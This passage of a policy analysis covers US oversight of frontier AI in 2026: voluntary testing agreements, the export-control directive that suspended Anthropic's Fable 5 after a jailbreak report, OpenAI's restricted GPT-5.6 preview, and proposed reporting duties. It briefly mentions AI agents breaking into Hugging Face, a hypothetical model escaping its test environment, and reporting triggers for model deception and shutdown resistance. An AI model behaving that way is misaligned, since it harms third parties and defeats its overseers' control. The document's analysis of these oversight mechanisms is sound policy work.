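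Of the five requirements for reliable visibility, the voluntary agreements come closest to meeting the requirement that officials be able to check what a developer tells them. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and government testers can use classified methods. If the law required developers to file reports but not to provide access, officials could easily learn less than they do under these agreements.

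The voluntary terms are weaker on timing. Both the testing agreements and the framework allow access before release, and 30 days would be generous by the standards of outside testing. But neither has a published minimum period or a reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers a capability. Companies sometimes report discoveries anyway, as they did with the cryptography findings. At the December 3 meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", so officials had learned enough to form a view. But the companies chose to tell them, and nothing in the published terms guarantees that companies will do so next time.

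Officials also have no assured way to get a complete account of what a developer knows about its model. The order lets a developer hand over a model without its own test results, so an agency with a few weeks to examine it might spend much of that time rediscovering what the company already knows. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies that want a good relationship with the NSA will probably answer many of these questions, but a company with an embarrassing result has a reason to answer less fully.

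The lists of participants overlap, but they do not match.

| Company | Named in a CAISI announcement, 2024 or May 2026 | Reported at the August 4 meeting | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

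Most of the large American developers take part in some voluntary agreement, which is an achievement for a system without legal force. The larger gap is in open-weight models, including those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are nearly as capable as the best American models. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the reviews are too short to find the risks.

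Information about cyber capabilities can reach people able to use it. The NSA and CISA can help protect networks, the clearinghouse can coordinate patches, and trusted partners can repair their systems before the public gets the model. The order makes no similar arrangement for biological findings. If officials wanted more time for repairs, neither the agreements nor the framework would let them insist on it. They would have to persuade the developer or find another legal power.

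According to The Next Web, supporters reply that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years later. This is a good argument for having started with voluntary access, and CAISI's completed evaluations support it. It is a weaker argument for relying on voluntary access indefinitely, because officials need the information most when a developer has found something it would rather not share.

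## How federal requests came to decide releases in 2026

The voluntary agreements let officials test a model but not stop its release. In June 2026, officials still decided twice who could use new American models. The Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers because the White House asked it to.

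### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic attacked the model's safeguards together with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. The government then approved the deployment, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

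Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's.

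At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while Quartz (2026) reports roughly 90 minutes' notice. Either way, the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

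The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called the flaws minor and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

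Officials still had good reason to take the report seriously. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking skills. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if users could easily bypass the safeguards, the risk might be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. The public evidence supports an urgent repair more than withdrawing the model from every customer.

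Anthropic's engineers met with officials almost daily. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported that on June 19, while the controls were still in force, President Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a national security threat. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

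By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for their research. Officials now had better prospects of getting both reports and access, though no new law required either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce also kept the power to pull back access.

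### Whether export control law reaches the use of a model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Export control law normally works through published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. An is-informed letter lets Commerce tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and the requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

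Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

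Both grounds depend on something being exported, and it isn't obvious what that was. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- *The weights.* These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers only send prompts to Anthropic's servers, and the weights never leave them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
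- *The model's answers.* The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Some answers arguably qualify. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the very point in dispute.
- *Access to the running model.* The letter treated this as an export, contrary to the position Commerce had taken for years. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export control bureau concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands.

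In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. Rozenshtein nonetheless finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. The directive's reach seems to be its weakest part, because a risk involving a few countries does not easily justify requiring a licence for someone like a Canadian accountant.

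Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the court may never rule on this question. Until a court or Congress settles it, any developer that serves foreign customers could receive a similar letter.

### GPT-5.6, from request to release

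OpenAI had been showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do since before Anthropic shut off its models. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. According to the same report, Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

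On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 government-approved organisations were included. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and mentions only that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman told his staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

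A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In OpenAI's tests, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and pieces of exploits but did not build a complete working exploit on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. The government had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell which of these results mattered.

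CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. Yet Lutnick had posted a week earlier that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

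### Gold Eagle and the months after

The White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had ordered in June, on July 14 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The announcement does not give Gold Eagle power over AI models (White House, 2026).

Three days later CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that Gold Eagle would decide which organisations get early access to new models, so Anthropic and OpenAI would need Washington's agreement to their partner lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays the report along with an official's denial that the government approves releases. In September a legal alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), still described Gold Eagle as a channel for sharing vulnerabilities. CNBC's account is plausible because the June order already invited developers and officials to choose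 trusted partners together, but no public document confirms that Gold Eagle can veto partners.

The administration finished its voluntary review framework in August, so later releases had a process that GPT-5.6 lacked. The framework's text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and right were calling for its publication.

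It is hard to establish what has happened in practice since then. VandeHei's reports of rejected models and a requested pause in encryption research suggest that informal pressure has continued and spread from releases to research. But developers also delay models for their own reasons, as Anthropic did in November. Without a public record of the government's requests, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company delayed a model out of its own caution or because of federal pressure.

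### The charge of approval without a statute

Critics conclude that government access to models has turned into government approval of their release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which makes this case at greatest length, argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that Congress authorised none of this. It warns that an administration could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democratic one. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also sees a "de facto licensing regime".

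The Anthropic case made the danger of favouritism more concrete. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. On June 4, eight days before the directive, WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) quoted a Cato Institute analyst who warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on comparable models.

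None of this proves retaliation. If Sacks is right, officials used the law only after Anthropic refused their request to act. They also restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks, although OpenAI had no similar quarrel with them. Some of the administration's allies disliked that decision. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy.

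The administration says the reviews are voluntary and the companies decide. That is plainly wrong for Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It may be literally true for OpenAI, which called its cooperation voluntary, and no known legal order backed the request. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in an evening, and could reasonably expect a refusal to have serious consequences. During the preview, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted by teiss. He later called the talks "a very productive process".

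### Does early access drift into licensing?

Opponents of a federal reporting window can find support in the GPT-5.6 case. OpenAI showed officials the model early, and the officials used what they learned to ask for a restricted launch. Within weeks, a source described the end of testing as a green light. The June order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent this, and Commerce imposed a licence on Anthropic only ten days after the order was issued.

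The Anthropic case fits this theory badly. Government testers had access to Fable 5 before its launch and, according to the only available account, were content for the launch to go ahead. Officials changed course after the release because of a private company's report, and they acted under a law from 2018. They could have sent the same letter even if CAISI had never tested a model. CAISI's tests may even have helped to end the controls.

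Earlier experience also suggests that giving the government access to tests doesn't always lead to government approval of releases. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test models before release. For more than a year, the Biden administration also required companies to share safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. If Axios is right that the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, neither arrangement had previously led officials to ask for a restricted launch. This evidence is limited because earlier models gave officials less reason to ask, but it suggests that more powerful models contributed at least as much to the change as early access did.

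### Would a law have limited the officials?

Supporters of legislation draw the opposite lesson, that officials improvise when they have no statute to follow. The June 12 directive supports their view. Officials were worried about one jailbreak but used a law about foreigners, and so cut off American customers too. They and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a standard might have prevented the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

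Anthropic and other companies have since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials could still have disagreed if they'd had such a score, but they would have had to say on which points.

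OpenAI's experience was calmer but also improvised. When the preview launched, its executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Both companies asked for a repeatable process. After the controls ended, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a comment quoted by Paubox.

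A law requiring 30 days of access before release would not by itself have stopped Commerce from sending its June 12 letter, because it would have left export controls unchanged. To limit officials' discretion, Congress would also have to restrict the other powers they can use against a model. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, whatever authority the government relies on. Rozenshtein wants meaningful standards and a defined process.

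Such a law might also give officials more power than they have now. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, which would amount to a full approval requirement for some models. Congress could instead create a reporting window without a power to block. Nobody had tried this arrangement, so the two cases do not show that it would fail.

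Informal requests would be harder to control. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without a published legal order, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might do so again under almost any statute. Congress could at least require officials to make any request for delay in writing, give reasons, and disclose the request later. If this rule had applied in June, the public could have compared the White House's claim that it does not grant permission for releases with what its officials asked for.

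## Duties to report a dangerous capability once it is found

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave federal officials a legal right to developers' test results until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two House bills would create a reporting duty, and several states and the European Union have already passed laws that include one. Nearly all of these rules require developers to report incidents, but only one of the bills clearly requires them to report a dangerous capability that they find in a test.

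### The first federal duty

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. The order applied to models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The definition that O'Brien and colleagues quote included models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

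The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024 and then proposed a permanent rule on September 9. The rule, announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), would have required developers of the most powerful models and companies with the most powerful computing clusters to report every quarter. Their reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Trump revoked the underlying executive order before Commerce finalized the rule.

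A big advantage of quarterly reports is that nobody has to decide whether a result is alarming enough to send. Officials receive the dull results along with the worrying ones, so they can see a capability growing. But three months can be too long to wait. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using the model, so a quarterly report could easily have reached Commerce after the public had read the system card.

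Officials also needed to be able to use what they received. O'Brien and colleagues, writing while the order was in force, found that poor coordination limited what the government could do with the reports. They also found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by a model.

### Incidents and capabilities

An incident is something that has happened, such as the theft of a model's weights or an attack a model carried out, while a capability is something a model could do. If a model takes over a simulated hospital network because testers told it to, the developer has found a dangerous capability, but no incident has occurred.

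A duty to report incidents is easier to write into law than a duty to report capabilities. An incident usually has a date, while the evidence for a capability may be only a set of scores that experts interpret differently. A company that hides an incident also risks being contradicted by a victim, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into. Incident reports show how models and safeguards fail in practice, which tests can only estimate.

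An incident report may come too late to prevent harm. The cryptography findings of 2026 came from tests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that anyone had used the weaknesses in an attack. A law that covered only incidents would probably not have required either company to tell the government about the findings, although they were among the most important security information any developer had that year.

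### Five sets of rules compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Illinois has since passed a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives.

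| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Main contents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation |
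| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents much like California's | 72 hours | Date, why it qualifies, short description | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Harm, chain of events, model involved, response | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover |
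| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Unauthorised access to weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Date, why it qualifies, whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Misbehaviour, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Description, date of discovery, known causes, security implications | $2 million per violation per day |

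Reporting deadlines vary a lot, even though the rules have similar aims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, found that state laws and international frameworks agree on most of what a developer should do, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks. They agree less on how quickly a developer should report an incident.

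The FRONTIER Act borrows much of California's approach but is usefully stricter, since a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill also requires large developers to send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. If it first gives the model to customers in confidence for security reasons, it can delay publication, but Commerce must have the report by the time those customers get the model.

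Under these provisions, officials would learn something about capabilities, but on the developer's schedule. The bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In a quarterly summary, a developer could describe the risk in general terms and leave out the test that revealed it.

State laws might not fill the gap for long. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and warns that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about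 serious incidents.

Neither federal bill has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, ten members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately (Trahan 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

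### Inside the AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. The bill covers capabilities as well as incidents. A developer would have seven days to report to the commerce secretary once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report.

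The cyber trigger covers capabilities that could materially enable or speed up attacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. The capability must be of a scale, speed or sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The ability to find vulnerabilities, or to combine them into a working attack, can be enough even if nobody has carried out an attack.

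The weapons trigger covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It applies only if a model helps people who would not otherwise have the capability. A model that only saves time for an expert weapons scientist might therefore not count, but one that helps a chemistry student do the same work probably would.

A third capability trigger covers models that can greatly speed up AI research. It applies only if the model shows this ability "when unprompted", which is an odd condition because researchers normally prompt a model to do research. A developer could argue that even a very capable research model falls outside the trigger.

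The bill's reporting triggers also include misbehaviour, such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown, and the theft of model weights. Developers do not have to report misbehaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, provided that the model is not in public use and would not behave similarly if it were. This exemption lets researchers test for misbehaviour without reporting every instance they provoke. It does not cover the cyber and weapons triggers, nor should it, because developers usually discover those capabilities in tests.

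The near-miss clause also requires a developer to report a case in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to its own safeguards, prevented it. Suppose a company accidentally leaves a model without safeguards open to the public for a weekend, and only students wanting homework help find it. The company would have to report this, because only the users' harmless intentions prevented an attack. The clause would not apply if a filter had stopped a real attacker at the last moment. That seems a mistake, because officials would also want to know about a safeguard that barely worked.

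The first report must describe the capability or incident, give the date of discovery, and set out any known causes and security implications. The developer only has to include what it knows at the time, but it must send supplemental reports as it learns more and as it takes steps to reduce the risk. The bill does not specifically require test results, the model version or the amount of elicitation, although the secretary could add them by regulation. Without these details, officials might struggle to judge whether a developer's concern was justified.

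*Notice to Congress.* The secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The deadline for supplemental reports is 30 days. The text appears to set no deadline for an ordinary first report, which looks like a drafting error. As a result, Congress might not hear about a newly discovered capability until the developer sends an update.

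A more serious problem is that the duty covers only models that Commerce has designated, using thresholds it would have 180 days to write. A new model is most likely to surprise its developer before anyone in government has heard of it. Unless the regulations automatically cover every model that passes a threshold, including models in training, the seven-day deadline might not apply when it would be most useful.

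### One cyber test under each rule

Suppose all these rules and the 2024 Commerce proposal are in force, and a company covered by all of them is training a new model. On day 0, a saved copy of the model takes over a simulated network with active defenders, which none of the company's earlier models could do. The engineers suspect a fault in the simulation, run the test again, and confirm the result on day 5. Staff start using the model on day 30. Trusted partners get it in confidence on day 90, and the public gets it on day 120. Nobody steals the weights, and the model attacks only what its testers tell it to attack.

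Suppose also that the company sent its last quarterly reports the day before the test.

| Rule | First report likely to reflect the test | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Initial report to Commerce | 7 or 12 |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Quarterly report with red-teaming results | About 90 |
| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and a fuller report when partners get the model | About 90 |
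| California SB 53 | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | About 90 |
| EU code of practice | Report on the model when it goes on the European market | 120 |
| New York RAISE Act | No incident report due | None |

The AI Incident Reporting Act has two possible deadlines because the company could argue about when it reasonably believed the result. Five days of checking seems fair, but a company that wanted more time could keep finding reasons to rerun the test. Congress might not hear about the result at all, because a model that only the company's staff can use may not present an imminent risk.

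The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to keep assessing their risk management. If the assessor determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. This could warn the government sooner, but a model that is still inside the company might not qualify as an imminent risk. Otherwise the assessor would report at least every six months, which could be well after the model's public release.

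Suppose that on day 40 the model breaks out of its test environment and gets into another company's servers. The FRONTIER Act would probably treat this as a loss of control, so the company would have to report it to Commerce by day 43. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the company until day 47. California might not require a report if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require the escape to be reported sooner than the other bill would, but it could leave officials waiting nearly three months to learn of the capability that made the escape possible.

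Under a seven-day deadline, if Anthropic's staff had recognised Mythos Preview's cyber capability on February 24, the day internal use began, Anthropic would have had to report it to the government by March 3, five weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic may have told officials before it told the public anyway, but the law would have required it to.

### Older duties to report hazards and attacks

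Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a chemical company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. EPA guidance generally allows 30 days. A worrying animal study can trigger this duty, even if the chemical has never hurt a person.

The duty to report chemical risks is a close precedent for reporting capabilities, because it is triggered by a finding about what a product could do. It shows that Congress can write such a duty without waiting for a disaster. But unlike a chemical's toxicity, a model's abilities can change from one month to the next, as Mythos Preview's did. Thirty days would be a long time to wait for a report on a model that staff already use and that thieves could copy.

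The chemical law also excuses a company from reporting if it knows the EPA already has adequate information. An AI law will need a similar exception. Most new frontier models can now find and exploit software flaws, so each might satisfy the AI Incident Reporting Act's cyber trigger. If Commerce received a nearly identical report about each model, its staff could miss the one describing something new. The regulations could require a report only when a model does something that the developer's earlier reports did not cover.

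Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It directs CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report major incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. They must also send updates when they learn substantially more. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 72-hour deadline. This makes sense for stolen weights or an escaped model, because a company under attack can often say what has happened long before it knows how, but an unfamiliar capability is harder to describe in three days.

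O'Brien and colleagues base their proposed reporting system on software security, where a researcher who finds a vulnerability normally tells the software's owner privately so the owner can fix it before attackers learn of it. As an example of how too many reports can overwhelm an agency, they cite the CyberTipline, a US clearinghouse that has had trouble managing the reports of child sexual abuse material it receives from online platforms.

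### Fast reports and accurate reports

Seven days is too short to understand a new capability properly. Testers may need to check that the model did not exploit a fault in the test, try better ways to elicit the capability, and find out whether older models have it too. Trials with human participants, such as Anthropic's biology trial, take even longer.

A short first notice, with the full results a few weeks later, would avoid most of this problem. The notice could state what the model did, which version did it, how confident the developer is and what tests remain. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to this by directing Commerce to design its rules so that developers can report before they have all the facts.

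Early reporting is risky because officials may act on a report as quickly as they did on the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak. If a preliminary report can lead to a model's withdrawal within days, developers will want to be very sure before they send one. They would report earlier and more frankly if they could expect officials to ask questions or run their own tests before restricting a model, except in an emergency.

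Waiting to make a report accurate can also do harm, because a month's delay is a month in which the people who protect hospitals and power grids could have been finding and repairing flaws. An early report that turns out to be wrong takes up some of officials' time and may worry them unnecessarily. For a serious cyber capability, the delay seems much worse than the error, which supports a short deadline with room for corrections.

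### Could a duty to report discourage testing?

A developer that has never tested its model cannot reasonably believe that the model is dangerous. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires developers to report what they find, but not to test. A company that expected an unwelcome result could delay the test until after an important launch, use weak elicitation, or keep its conclusions vague. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has the same weakness, because it applies to information a company obtains but does not require the company to conduct a study.

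It's hard to say how often a duty to report would deter developers from testing. They have other reasons to test. They need to know which safeguards to build, customers ask about security, and a company that releases a dangerous model without testing it risks lawsuits and disgrace. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in August 2024, while Biden's reporting duty was in force. This is only weak evidence that such a duty doesn't deter testing, since both companies were already committed to testing and their models were much less capable than today's. Companies would more likely keep running their standard tests but do less of the open-ended probing that reveals unexpected capabilities.

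Congress could limit what the government may do with a report, as Moran's bill does, to reduce the temptation to skip tests. It could also settle in advance what triggers a report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make each developer's safety framework state how it tests for each risk and at what point it notifies federal authorities. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and examine whether developers follow them. Skipping a test to avoid a report would then be harder, because an examiner could see that the test was missing.

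ARI would also require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report any material change within four business days. This combines the regular reports of the 2024 Commerce rule with quick warning of changes. A similar arrangement for cyber and biological capabilities would let officials see ordinary results as well as alarming ones, and if a developer stopped testing, its next report would have an obvious gap.

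The two House bills could also make up for each other's weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit, but it would not make them report a capability within days of finding it. The AI Incident Reporting Act sets that deadline but does not require testing. If Congress combined them, a developer could still avoid reporting a capability by skipping the test, but it would have to explain the missing test to its auditor.

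## Duties to give access before release, and the models covered

Under both House bills, officials would rely mostly on tests that the developer chose and either ran or paid for. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants the NSA to have each new frontier model three weeks before its release. Two proposals from December 2026 would also let the government stop a release. None of these plans has become law, and they differ on who should test a model, when testing should start and which models to cover.

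### Warner's 21 days

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it "into interstate or foreign commerce". According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), this would be the first federal mandate for pre-release access.

The developer would have to hand over the model weights and the files and software needed to run them. NSA staff could then run the model on their own machines, train away its safeguards and repeat a test as often as their resources allowed. They could also use classified methods without showing them to the company. Like the June executive order, however, the bill has no provision for obtaining the developer's own test results.

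After testing, the NSA would send the developer security guidance but could not delay the release. King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't require testing to finish before release or provide a way to settle disputes over the results.

The bill would also open an NSA test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers. A power company could find out before a model's release how well the model can attack the company's control software. This access may be as valuable as the NSA's own testing, because the operators and suppliers are the ones who can repair the systems.

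A developer that skipped the access period would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. But the attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company could therefore release a model without telling the NSA, wait for the notice, and probably still avoid a fine by complying within the seven days.

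The fine would be even harder to apply to published weights, which a developer cannot withdraw. The fine covers a model "controlled by that person", and the developer could argue that it no longer controls a file anyone can download.

Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. A second Warner bill would create an AI Safety Board and set a 45-day period. An attempt to move that bill through the Senate failed on September 29.

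The committee may soon be friendlier to mandatory testing. In October, its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published a framework that calls for "continuous" testing by government and outside groups, and for standards that address open-source models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, so Cantwell could return as chair. But her framework contains no legislative text, and Warner will have to reintroduce his bills in the new Congress.

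### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

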